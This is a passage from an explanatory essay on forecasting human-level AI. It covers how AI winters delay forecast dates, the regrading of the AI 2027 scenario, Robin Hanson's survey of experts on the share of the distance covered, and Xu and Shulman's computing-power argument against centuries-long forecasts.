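For a forecast date of 2045, with 19 summer-years to go, the expected delay is 5.7 years. The most likely outcomes are no winter, which leaves the date at 2045, and one winter, which moves it to 2051. Each has a probability of about 38 percent. Two winters, which would move the date to 2057, have a probability of 18 percent, and three or more have a probability of roughly 7 percent.

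Winters matter less the sooner a forecaster expects human-level AI. For someone who expects it in 2029, there are only three summer-years in which a winter could begin, and a 14 percent chance that one will. Someone who expects it in 2100 should add about 22 years to allow for winters. Applying the same risk of winters to both forecasts therefore widens the gap between them, but the forecasters disagree because they estimate the remaining work differently.

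These averages depend heavily on how long a winter lasts. On Haigh's reading, the rule of succession gives a chance of about 4 percent a year that a winter starts, slightly lower than before, but each winter lasts 23 years. If research stopped completely during winters, the expected delay to 2045 would be about 18 years. The real delay would be shorter, since research continued through the slump.

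Another way to account for interruptions is to estimate the chance that they cause AI to miss a deadline. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) do this for a demanding kind of AGI, which can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is used on a large scale. They assume that a severe economic depression occurs once every 200 years, or roughly a 10 percent chance in 20 years, and that a depression would have a 50 percent chance of delaying such AGI beyond 2043. Multiplying the two gives a 5 percent chance that a depression occurs and causes this delay.

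Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make similar estimates for regulation, wars, pandemics and delays caused by AI itself. Multiplying their figures gives a 38 percent chance that none of the five kinds of interruption derails progress. But they give only about a 1 percent chance that their other five requirements, such as inventing the algorithms, making them cheap to run and building enough chips, will all be met. Most of their pessimism therefore comes from the technical and industrial obstacles, which reduce their estimate by a factor of nearly a hundred, while interruptions reduce it by a factor of less than three, to 0.4 percent. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, so the 0.4 percent should be treated with caution.

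Their method also does not show how long an interruption lasts. A project on course to finish in 2030 could lose ten years and still meet a 2043 deadline, while a project due in 2042 would miss it after losing two. Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, and not just whether it will arrive by a deadline, requires the length of the delay as well as its probability.

### Counting the same slow years twice

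To avoid counting winters twice, a forecaster has to know whether the original forecast left them out. Some forecasts say what they exclude. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) quotes a forecast of AGI by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg's most likely year was 2025 and his average was 2028, assuming that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". A forecaster could therefore adjust these dates for the risk of nuclear war without counting it twice. It is less clear whether Legg also meant to exclude a funding collapse, since that would be a much more ordinary event.

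An average past rate already includes the effect of past winters, so adding time for similar winters in the future counts them twice. Suppose researchers covered a tenth of the distance to human-level AI in 25 years. At that rate, the rest would take 225 years. If research stopped completely for six of the 25 years, the first tenth took 19 years of active research, and the remaining nine tenths would take 171. If winters keep taking up six of every 25 years, those 171 active years would still take 225 calendar years. Multiplying 225 by 25/19 to allow for winters would give 296 years, which is 71 too many.

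Whether a forecast already accounts for winters also depends on what the forecaster measured. Kurzweil's curve of computing speed per dollar kept rising through both conventional winters because hardware improved regardless of AI grants, so it doesn't measure how much a winter slows the rest of AI research. Kurzweil's critics can therefore add winters to his dates without double counting, but they have to argue, as Allen and Greaves did, that human-level AI depends on more than cheap computing.

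Trends that start after AlexNet's success in 2012 are simpler, because neither the conventional history nor Haigh's includes a winter since then. A forecaster who projects such a trend several decades ahead assumes there will be no more winters, unless they add a separate allowance for them.

### Lost skills and better hardware

The formula *L* × (1 − *s*) assumes that research returns to its normal speed as soon as funding recovers. If experienced people have left and nobody has trained their successors, the recovery will take longer. In the first worked example, suppose research climbs steadily from a quarter of its normal speed to full speed over the four years after the winter. Its average speed over those years is 62.5 percent of normal. This adds 1.5 years to the delay, which grows from 4.5 years to six.

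Evidence from the second winter suggests that AI lost some potential recruits, as openings for young researchers shrank, but kept most of its teachers. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers for other parts of computer science. However, some of what they taught belonged to approaches that were losing favour.

Improving hardware shortens the delay, because computers get cheaper during a winter and researchers can afterwards run experiments they could not have afforded before. In the same example, if better machines let researchers work at 1.5 times the normal speed after the winter, the remaining 6.5 summer-years of work would take 4.3 years, and the delay would shrink from 4.5 years to about 2.3. A large enough speedup could return the field to its old schedule.

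People who study the effects of pausing AI research call this stored-up potential "hardware overhang". AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for the same pattern in several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies. An example had to show steady progress, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend as better components became available.

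The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when a car with a jet engine broke the record for the first time. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Two years of very rapid gains did not quite bring the record back to the earlier trend, and then progress paused again. Optical cables did catch up fully after a pause, but that pause was technical, since the next generation of cables needed three simultaneous changes to work.

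AI Impacts concluded that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause in AI development. Some of its reasons apply to legal bans, which governments often extend or replace with other restrictions, but not to a winter that ends because investors and sponsors return. It also argued that money can come back quickly while people who have built careers elsewhere take longer to recruit, which applies to winters too. Hardware might also improve less during a future winter than it did during past ones, because AI is now one of the main markets for the chips it uses.

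Progress in a technology can also reverse, as it did with nuclear power. AI Impacts notes that American reactors were getting steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety regulation reversed the trend and costs rose dramatically. Advocates now hope that lighter regulation would bring costs back to their 1960s level. In the formula, the winter rate was negative, so the delay was longer than the interruption. The earlier AI winters brought no such reversal, because published methods remained available and computers kept improving.

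### What late milestones imply

If a forecaster's earlier predictions came true late, the final one may too, which is another reason to move its date. How far to move it depends on what delayed the earlier ones.

In 1999, Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029. Suppose something he had expected by 2009 did not happen until 2019. The effect on the 2029 date depends on why it was late. If a one-off interruption such as a winter caused the delay, and progress otherwise kept to his schedule, the date moves ten years, to 2039. If progress was half as fast as he had assumed, the 30 years he allowed become 60, and human-level AI arrives in 2059. If human-level AI doesn't depend on the late milestone, the date can stay at 2029. In each case, human-level AI could also arrive earlier, because progress can speed up after a late start.

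It can also be hard to establish that a forecaster missed a milestone. By one of his own counts, Kurzweil got 102 out of 108 predictions right. *Assessing Kurzweil* put his accuracy below 50 percent using ratings from outside assessors, and in the harshest ratings only 30 percent of his predictions were true and 57 percent were false. Even if everyone agreed on these scores, they would not give a delay in years, because a prediction that was false on its due date might have come true a year later or might never come true.

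Researchers recently applied the same reasoning to a more detailed forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI going from fully automating coding to far exceeding human abilities during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and estimates that progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The group lengthens the timeline in proportion, so the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32. Events predicted for the start of 2027 therefore move to about December 2027, and those predicted for the end of 2027 move to about July 2029.

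At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, reality fell only about three months behind over the roughly nine months of 2025 that the scenario covered. Moving the whole schedule back by three months would leave the start of the transition in 2027, whereas scaling the schedule to the slower pace delays the start by 11 months and the end by 18. Nine months of data are too little to tell which method is right. Scaling is better if the scenario's assumptions about speed were wrong throughout, but a fixed shift is better if the shortfall came from a temporary problem in 2025.

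The estimate also depends on the choice of milestones. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, the scenario predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5. The 65 percent figure averages over categories of prediction. AI Futures Project reports a median of 84 percent when it counts each prediction separately, which would put the transition between about May 2027 and July 2028. The group prefers the lower figure because nearly half of the individual predictions concerned computing power.

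The group also expects computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly, which moves its estimate later again, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. To avoid counting some of the same slowness twice, it first set its model to match the 65 percent pace with no future slowdown, and then added the slowdown.

Some forecasters have good reason not to move their dates when a benchmark score falls short of expectations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect human-level AI to come late because they think benchmarks measure progress towards it poorly, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. For them, a surprisingly low or high score is only weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

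A late milestone can also affect one of Kurzweil's dates but not the other. According to ma.hu, his 2045 forecast involves tiny robots that enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers. Human-level AI in 2029 doesn't require such robots. The economist John Quiggin, reviewing Kurzweil's ideas in 2005, found a lot of hype in nanotechnology but little progress. If the robots arrive decades late, people will not merge with machines by 2045 in the way Kurzweil describes, but human-level AI could still arrive by 2029.

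Quiggin reprinted that review in October 2026 with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) implies that a forecast date can recede by a year every year. If the remaining work stayed the same throughout, progress would have stopped permanently. But forecasters can keep saying "20 years" while the work shrinks, if they underestimated it at first. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2040. People who said "20 years" in 1965, 1985 and 2005 would have been wrong by 55, 35 and 15 years, and those who said it in 2020 would have been right.

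## Dating human-level AI by the share of the distance covered

The economist Robin Hanson surveyed only people with twenty years in one subfield of AI. He asked them what share of the distance to human-level AI had been covered in that time, and calculated the arrival date from their answers. The answers he collected between 2012 and 2017 implied that human-level AI was centuries away, whereas researchers who estimate the date directly tend to say 40 or 50 years.

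Hanson did AI research at Lockheed and NASA until 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probabilistic methods in AI, where he tried to judge how far the field had come since he left. A week later, in a blog post titled *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years. He had noticed no acceleration, and over thirty years he even saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks had been such a big advance. A few other people at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed, and over the next five years he asked experts he met elsewhere the same question.

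### From a share to a number of years

By the formula used earlier, a subfield that has covered a share *f* of the distance in *n* years needs another *n*(1 − *f*)/*f* years. After 20 years, a subfield that has covered 5 percent of the distance needs another 380 years, one that has covered 10 percent needs another 180, and one that has covered 20 percent needs another 80.

Small errors matter most when the share is small. An expert who says 4 percent instead of 5 adds 100 years to the wait, and one who says 6 percent removes 67. Around 20 percent, the same one-point error changes the wait by only about five years. The effect of a small error is proportional to 1/*f*², so halving the share makes the forecast four times as sensitive. People also tend to answer in round numbers. Someone whose impression is 7 percent will probably say either 5 or 10, and those two answers give waits 200 years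 apart.

The forecast also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. Suppose three experts say 1, 10 and 20 percent. Averaging their shares gives about 10.3 percent, which leaves about 174 years. Converting each share to years remaining first gives 1,980, 180 and 80 years, which average almost 750. The median avoids this problem, since the middle share (10 percent) always gives the middle wait (180 years).

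### What the experts told Hanson

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers by year and field. The last column below shows the formula's result for each answer, counting from the year the expert gave it.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few conference attendees | Probabilistic methods | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
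| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | Not given | 0 |
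| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier | Not given | 0 |
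| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. Computers are naturally good at it, so "human level" was an easy target there.

Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave Hanson no number. He said speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, and search engines were far better than people at finding all the pages relevant to a query. He thought deeper question answering still had far to go.

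The median answer is 5 percent, with or without the two answers that describe a field already past human level. Nobody reported acceleration in 2012, but from 2014 onwards, four of the six answers about pace described it, and three of those four placed it within the previous five years or less. The summary on the AI Impacts page counts only one report of acceleration, but the page's table includes all four.

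An average over twenty years is misleading if progress has recently sped up. Suppose half of the 10 percent that Kautz reported for language came in the last five years. The field would now be covering one percentage point a year, and at that speed the remaining 90 points would take 90 years instead of the 180 projected from the twenty-year average.

### Hanson's own dates

From the first few answers, Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably "at least a century" away at current rates of progress, and perhaps a great many centuries. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he estimated two to four centuries for a typical subfield, which matches shares of 5 to 10 percent. That estimate covers only AI built by the usual methods. The book is about brain emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains. Hanson expected those sooner, within roughly a century.

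Hanson later moved his estimate earlier. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after the release of the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, he put his median for human-level AI at roughly 2150. He said his uncertainty was wide but was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years. The 2150 date does not follow directly from his survey. The date covers any kind of human-level machine, and he thought an emulation slightly more likely to come first than an AI based on a language model.

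He also supported it with evidence about income. Human workers earn far more of the world's income than machines do, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. Hanson wrote that AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, and that the time to worry about AI displacing people would be when that share was high. This measure has the advantage of relying on payments rather than impressions of distance. But income depends on use as well as ability, so AI's share would stay low for some time after a capable system appeared. A small share can also become large quickly if it grows by a high percentage each year.

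In a blog post from around the end of 2023, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson gave another reason to expect a long wait. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that falling fertility will shrink the population and the economy, starting in about thirty years. An economy that halves every *H* years produces a finite amount of innovation, equal to what an economy that doubles every *D* years produces in *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years. With *D* = 23.9 and *H* = 60, this is about 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the decline gives roughly 73 more years' worth of innovation at past growth rates, followed by a pause that could last centuries. Other assumptions about fertility give between 58 and 92 years.

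Hanson thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before the pause. If his survey is right, the field could not do it, because it has 180 or 380 years of work left and would complete only the equivalent of 92 before the pause. The post gives no new median, but it fits poorly with a median of 2150, because by then the economy would have been shrinking for about a century unless something like human-level AI had already stopped the decline.

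He also argued against early surprises in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview. He pointed out that an average wait of two centuries can imply very different chances of arrival in the next few decades. If human-level AI depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely every year, the chance is half a percent a year, or 14 percent within thirty years. If it instead depends on 100 advances in sequence, each taking two years on average and each as unpredictable as the single breakthrough, the fast and slow steps would largely cancel out. The total would usually fall within about 20 years of 200, and an arrival within thirty years would be practically impossible.

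Hanson believes that AI is much closer to the second case, because most innovation consists of many small improvements and citations to research papers are distributed similarly in every field. Even if he is right, the calculation allows only for luck in the timing of the steps, not for the possibility that the experts misjudged the distance, which would make the average of 200 years wrong.

### A larger survey and a much earlier date

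A separate survey in 2016 asked machine learning researchers a similar question. They named their subfield, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated what fraction of the distance to human ability it had covered since they started. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the same arithmetic to both sets of answers and counted the remaining years from 2020. The median for Hanson's sample was 372 years. An answer of 5 percent in the 20 years to 2012 implies this figure, because the whole distance would take 400 years at that rate and 28 of them had passed by 2020.

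| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

Hanson suggested that experience might explain the gap between 372 and 36 years, since he had questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field. Experience does explain part of it, because restricting the 2016 survey to such people raises the median from 36 years to 142. But only eight respondents qualified, so a few different answers could have moved that figure by decades. Hanson also covered fields that the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers left out, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation.

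AI Impacts offers two explanations for why veterans' answers imply longer waits. Most of the progress may have been recent, so newcomers' careers cover only the fast years. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating, compared with 44 percent of those in Hanson's sample who commented on pace. Alternatively, newcomers may overestimate the significance of recent progress.

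If progress is steady, the formula should give the same estimate however long a researcher has been in the field. Suppose a field needs 100 years of work and is 40 years in. Someone who joined 20 years ago has seen 20 of the 80 years' work then remaining, or 25 percent, and the formula gives 60 more years. Someone who joined five years ago has seen 5 of 65 years' work, or 7.7 percent, and the formula also gives 60. The veterans and newcomers of 2016 disagreed by more than a century, so either progress was not steady or some of them were misjudging it.

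A third possible explanation is that the two groups gave nearly the same share for very different lengths of time. Counted from 2016, the veterans' median wait was 146 years, which corresponds to a share of about 12 percent in 20 years. The newcomers' median wait was 28 years, which corresponds to about 15 percent for someone five years into the job. If people say "a bit over a tenth" whatever period they are asked about, the calculated date depends mainly on how long they have been employed.

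### Whether experts can judge the distance

Hanson doesn't claim that experts are good at predicting dates. In the AI Impacts interview, he argued that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. For example, they predict that most people will lose their jobs much later than computers will be able to do nearly everything, a gap like the one in the 2023 survey. He explained this with construal-level theory, the psychological idea that people neglect messy details when they think about something broad and distant. He said that someone who has worked on the same problems for twenty years will be well aware of the obstacles nobody has overcome.

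The 2016 results count against this defence. AI Impacts notes that the same survey also asked directly for the year in which human-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing. The median answer was 2056, the same date implied by the question about shares. If the broad question made people overconfident and the narrow one corrected for this, the date implied by the shares should have been later. The match could be a coincidence, since other ways of asking about dates gave less consistent answers, but it suggests that Hanson's dates were late mainly because of whom he asked.

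Experts on the same subject also disagreed. In 2013 Cardie thought language processing had come 20 percent of the way in twenty years, which implies human-level language ability in 2093. Three years later Kautz, even though he had noticed an acceleration, put it at 10 percent, which implies 2196. Faltings and Kautz considered constraint satisfaction finished, while Rossi thought constraint reasoning had come only a tenth of the way and was slowing down. They may have had different tasks in mind, in which case a reader cannot tell which tasks the percentages describe.

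Researchers' estimates of how much work remains may change as they make progress. A team that solves what it took to be half of a problem often discovers that the other half is larger than it looked. Experts can then honestly report a smaller share of the distance covered after a decade of good work than they would have reported before it. The remaining work can also turn out to be smaller than expected, when one new method removes obstacles that had looked separate.

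Hanson's sample was also informal. He questioned people he met at conferences and private events. Norvig's answer wasn't independent of the others, because he had attended one of Hanson's talks and was responding to what Cardie and Faltings had said. Meese studies early vision in people, so he may have been describing how well scientists understand it rather than what machines can do. Anyone who had spent twenty years in a single subfield by 2012 had chosen it before neural networks took over much of AI, so they might be good judges of the old obstacles but not of the new methods.

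Hanson told AI Impacts that past experience, which his survey relies on, is relevant if "we're in a similar regime" of problems, tools, people and incentives. The tools and people have changed a great deal since the twenty years his experts described. Large companies now train general neural networks on huge collections of data, whereas most of his respondents worked in fields that built separate systems for separate tasks. Critics also object to measuring progress in calendar years, because computing power grew so much over the same period.

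### Which subfields have to reach human level

The share of the distance covered in one subfield gives a date only for that subfield. To date human-level AI, a forecaster must also decide how many subfields have to reach human level. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches that level, but acknowledges that a few important subfields might be enough, or that some necessary subfields might not exist yet.

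The date depends heavily on which subfields have to reach human level. If human-level language ability were sufficient, Cardie's answer would give 2093. The median of Hanson's sample gives 2392. If every subfield had to reach that level, the date would be no earlier than about the year 6000, because Husfeldt estimated that explaining things to people had come less than half a percent of the way.

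The definition of human-level AI covers nearly all cognitive work, which is a reason to use a demanding rule. But a breakthrough in one subfield can advance several others. For example, a system that can read, write and reason in ordinary language can also help with training, explanation and data analysis. Waiting for each subfield to finish at its own past speed assumes that this never happens. Grasping objects is hard for robots, but the definition does not require physical skills.

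The 2016 answers were inconsistent across fields. Respondents who described machine learning or deep learning in general implied a median wait of 32 years, while those who described narrower fields implied 44. If human-level machine learning includes human-level ability in each of its branches, the field as a whole should not reach that level before the typical branch does.

Leaving out finished fields can also distort the median if a forecaster wants to know when the typical subfield will reach human level. AI Impacts excluded answers of 100 percent or more from the 2016 data because it wanted to know how much work remained in the other fields. This removed only four of the 111 answers, so the effect was small, but it could be large with more finished fields. Suppose four of ten subfields have already reached human level, and the other six need 50, 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400 years. The median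 for all ten is 75 years, but for the unfinished six it is 175.

Hanson worried about the opposite error, that people looking back could pick out areas that had made great progress and call them fields. He therefore wanted experts to judge each field "as it was conceived twenty years ago". In 1992, for example, few people would have listed generating pictures from written descriptions as a branch of AI. A survey that added it because it later went well would overstate how fast AI as a whole had progressed.

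This rule is a reasonable guard against choosing winners, but it excludes progress in an unforeseen direction even if that progress brings human-level AI closer. If experts must not add new successes to a field, they also should not add new difficulties once the field has met its old goals.

### How three of the answers have held up

Each answer can also be checked, because it implies a share for 2026. Cardie's 20 percent in twenty years is one percentage point a year, so by 2026 language processing should have covered 33 percent of the distance from its state in 1993 to human ability. Mitchell's 5 percent implies 8.5 percent for analogical reasoning by 2026, and Dollar's answer implies less than 1.6 percent for robotic grasping.

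The forecast for language looks badly wrong. Researchers in 1993 were trying to get computers to parse sentences, translate, extract facts from news reports and answer questions about a text. Commercial language models now do all of this, including much of the deeper question answering that Norvig thought was far off. They also carry out work that starts from written instructions. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified, for example, begins with a description of a software fault in ordinary English, and by mid-2025 the best system could fix most of these faults.

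These models still make things up and sometimes misread what people want, so one could argue that they fall short of human ability. But for the forecast to hold, two thirds of the original distance must remain. That would mean nearly everything the field was working on in 1993 made up about a third of the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's rule about judging fields as people conceived them at the time.

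In his 2012 post, Hanson wrote that the most impressive demonstration he saw at the conference was a system that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences as true of the video and 7.9 percent as describing something important in it. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive", given the difficulty of the problem. Accurate video description is now a common feature of commercial AI models.

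The evidence on analogical reasoning is less clear. Around 1990, Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter developed Copycat, a program for letter puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" By the early 2020s, a general OpenAI language model that nobody had designed for such puzzles solved nine out of ten in an informal trial. It failed on one that required noticing that *z* has no letter after it. The figure of 8.5 percent is far too low as a measure of progress on Copycat's own puzzles.

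Ten puzzles are a very small test, however, and a model trained on text from the internet may have seen similar ones with their solutions. Mitchell's field also aimed at more than letter strings. People use analogies to see that a new legal dispute resembles an old one, or that a method from one science might work in another, and solving letter-string puzzles does not show that a model can do this as reliably as a person. Progress since 2012 has almost certainly been faster than a quarter of a percentage point a year, but this evidence does not show whether the field has covered 30 percent of the distance or 90 percent.

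Robotic grasping fits the late forecasts best. Robots pick up many kinds of goods in warehouses, where engineers control the lighting, the containers and the range of objects. Unfamiliar things in an ordinary home, such as a tangled cable or a half-open bag of flour, still appear to be much harder for robots to handle than for people. Even so, Dollar's rate allows only about half a percentage point of progress between 2014 and 2026, and a gain of 10 points would have been at least 16 times as fast. He had already noticed acceleration when he answered, so he might not have endorsed the formula's assumption of a constant rate.

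AI experts have continued to underestimate progress since Hanson's survey ended. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Experts expected slower progress than occurred, but they did better than the general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The comparison with Hanson's survey is indirect because Todd scored short-term predictions, not estimates of the share of the distance covered. Todd's results support Hanson's preference for specialists over outsiders, but also suggest that specialists can be too pessimistic about their own field.

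Hanson would have reason to distrust a verdict based on how impressive current systems seem. He left physics for AI in the 1980s because demonstrations impressed him, and he sees the present boom as one more in a series. If nobody could judge the remaining distance in 2012, people in 2026 may not be able to either. The check can show that particular fields moved faster than the survey implied, but not how far they still have to go.

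Experts asked the same question today would probably give answers that imply much earlier dates. If a language researcher thought the field had covered 60 percent of the distance since 2006, the rest would take another 13 years at the same rate, or five years if the estimate were 80 percent. These forecasts would use the same formula as Hanson's and rely on the same kind of impression, but of a fast period instead of a slow one.

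## Why the choice of scale changes the answer by centuries

Hanson's formula assumes that a field progresses toward human-level AI at an even pace. The researchers Mark Xu and Carl Shulman used a savings account to show how wrong that assumption can be. A deposit of $1 that grows by 10 percent a year takes about 241 years to reach $10 billion. Measured in dollars, the account is a tenth of the way there when it reaches $1 billion, after about 217 years. Multiplying 217 by ten gives a forecast of about 2,170 years in total, even though the account is only 24 years from its goal.

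The saver could instead count how many times the balance has grown tenfold. There are ten such steps between $1 and $10 billion, and each takes about 24 years. On this scale the account is a tenth of the way there when it holds $10, and multiplying 24 by ten gives roughly the right answer. This is a logarithmic scale, on which anything that grows by a constant percentage rises in a straight line.

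The same choice arises when progress is measured as a share of the distance to human-level AI. A subfield that has covered 5 percent in 20 years needs another 380 years by linear extrapolation. If the share covered instead doubles every five years, it reaches 100 percent after 4.3 doublings, or about 22 years. With a doubling time of ten years it takes 43 years, and with 20 years it takes 86. A forecaster can't determine from an answer of "5 percent" alone which of these extrapolations to use.

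Hanson also asked whether the pace had changed, which helps a little in choosing a scale. If the share had doubled every five years, more than half of the progress in those 20 years would have come in the last five. His respondents in 2012 had noticed no acceleration. But "steady" is ambiguous too. Suppose a speech recogniser makes 40 mistakes per hundred words, then 20 five years later, then 10 after another five. One researcher might call that steady progress because the error rate keeps halving, and another might call it a slowdown because each improvement removes fewer mistakes than the last.

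### The computing power implied by a 372-year wait

Xu and Shulman then turned to the median of 372 years from Hanson's sample. Extrapolating a past rate of progress assumes that past conditions continue. In the two decades before Hanson's survey, those conditions included a roughly thousandfold increase in the computing power available to AI researchers. They therefore asked how much computing power there would be after 372 years if that growth also continued.

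Their calculation counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs when it trains a model:

1. If the world economy grows by 3.5 percent a year and spending on the largest training run keeps pace, spending multiplies by about 10^5 in 372 years.
2. If computing gets ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, there are 48 tenfold price cuts in that time, so each dollar buys 10^48 times as much.
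3. Together, these multiply the size of the largest training run by 10^53.
4. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which they took as the frontier, needed about 10^23 FLOP. The largest run at the end of the period would therefore use 10^76 FLOP.

They left out the growing share of the economy that goes to AI, which would have made the total larger still.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offers two comparisons for judging whether 10^76 is a lot, both based on what produced human intelligence. A brain that performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. For evolution, Davidson uses his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate that the nervous systems of all animals throughout history performed about 10^41 FLOP.

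A run of 10^76 FLOP could repeat all of that animal computation 10^35 times. It is also physically out of reach for ordinary computers, because erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. All the sunlight that has ever fallen on the Earth would supply enough energy for about 10^55 erasures at room temperature, and each FLOP involves many erasures.

Xu and Shulman argue by reductio ad absurdum, rejecting a claim because it leads to an absurd result. Evolution produced human intelligence without aiming at it. Researchers who know what they are looking for should not need enough computing power to repeat the whole process 10^35 times, so something in the 372-year forecast must be wrong.

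The table applies the same calculation to the medians from the 2016 survey.

| Median wait from 2020 | Spending grows by | FLOP per dollar grow by | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 years (Hanson's sample) | 10^5 | 10^48 | 10^76 FLOP |
| 142 years (2016, at least 20 years in the field) | 10^2 | 10^18 | 10^43 FLOP |
| 86 years (2016, at least 10 years) | 20 | 10^11 | 10^35 FLOP |
| 36 years (2016, all usable answers) | 3 | 10^5 | 10^28 FLOP |

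The 142-year wait leads to a run about a hundred times the size of evolution's. Xu and Shulman considered that more arguable but still extremely high, since it assumes human designers are no more efficient than natural selection. The two shorter waits lead to totals well below evolution's, so the reductio doesn't apply to them.

They also objected that the shortest waits depend on growth that can't last, because they extrapolate linearly from a fast period. Some respondents in 2016 were describing deep learning during years when the computing power behind the largest models grew about tenfold annually. Thirty years of growth at that rate would multiply computing power by 10^30. Prices falling at the past rate would account for a factor of less than 10^4, so spending would have to rise to billions of billions of times the annual output of the world economy.

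The reductio shows that the 372-year forecast is wrong, but not which of its assumptions is at fault. The experts may have underestimated how far they had come. Xu and Shulman suspected that perceived progress mostly comes in the last few tenfold increases in resources. They gave the example of chimpanzees, whose brains are more than a tenth the size of a human's and which appeared after more than 99 percent of evolution's time had passed. Yet most people would say an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was far less than 90 percent of the way to human level. An expert judging evolution in the same way would have reported very little progress until almost the end.

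### Whether computing power is the right thing to count

But computing power may not be the bottleneck. A machine capable of 10^76 FLOP is useless to someone who doesn't know what program to run on it, which was Allen and Greaves's objection to Kurzweil. If progress depends mainly on new ideas, a field could need 372 more years however cheap computers become. Recent work gives this some support, as two estimates quoted in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* attribute about half of AI progress to better software.

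But with enough computing power, researchers could search for a good program by trial and error, as evolution did. The disagreement is mainly about how far they could do this. The estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems, so a simulation would also have to supply bodies, rivals and an environment. Evolution may also have been unusually lucky on Earth, and our own existence can't rule this out, because observers exist only on planets where it succeeded. Xu and Shulman thought luck was an unlikely explanation, since separate lineages of animals have evolved similar abilities independently. A surplus of 35 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) leaves room for a great deal of extra computation to simulate the environment and make up for bad luck. The surplus of two orders in the 142-year case leaves little, so the reply is much stronger there.

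Hanson can't easily use this reply, because he has suggested that progress in algorithms depends heavily on hardware. In his view, there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough.

He has another answer, because elsewhere he measures the distance to human-level AI in doublings of the economy. Writing about what would happen if brain emulations came first, he counted three centuries as about twenty doublings at today's pace. If emulations arrived halfway through, the remaining ten doublings would take only ten months in an economy that doubled every month. The centuries in his forecast therefore stand for an amount of growth, and human-level AI would come much sooner if growth sped up.

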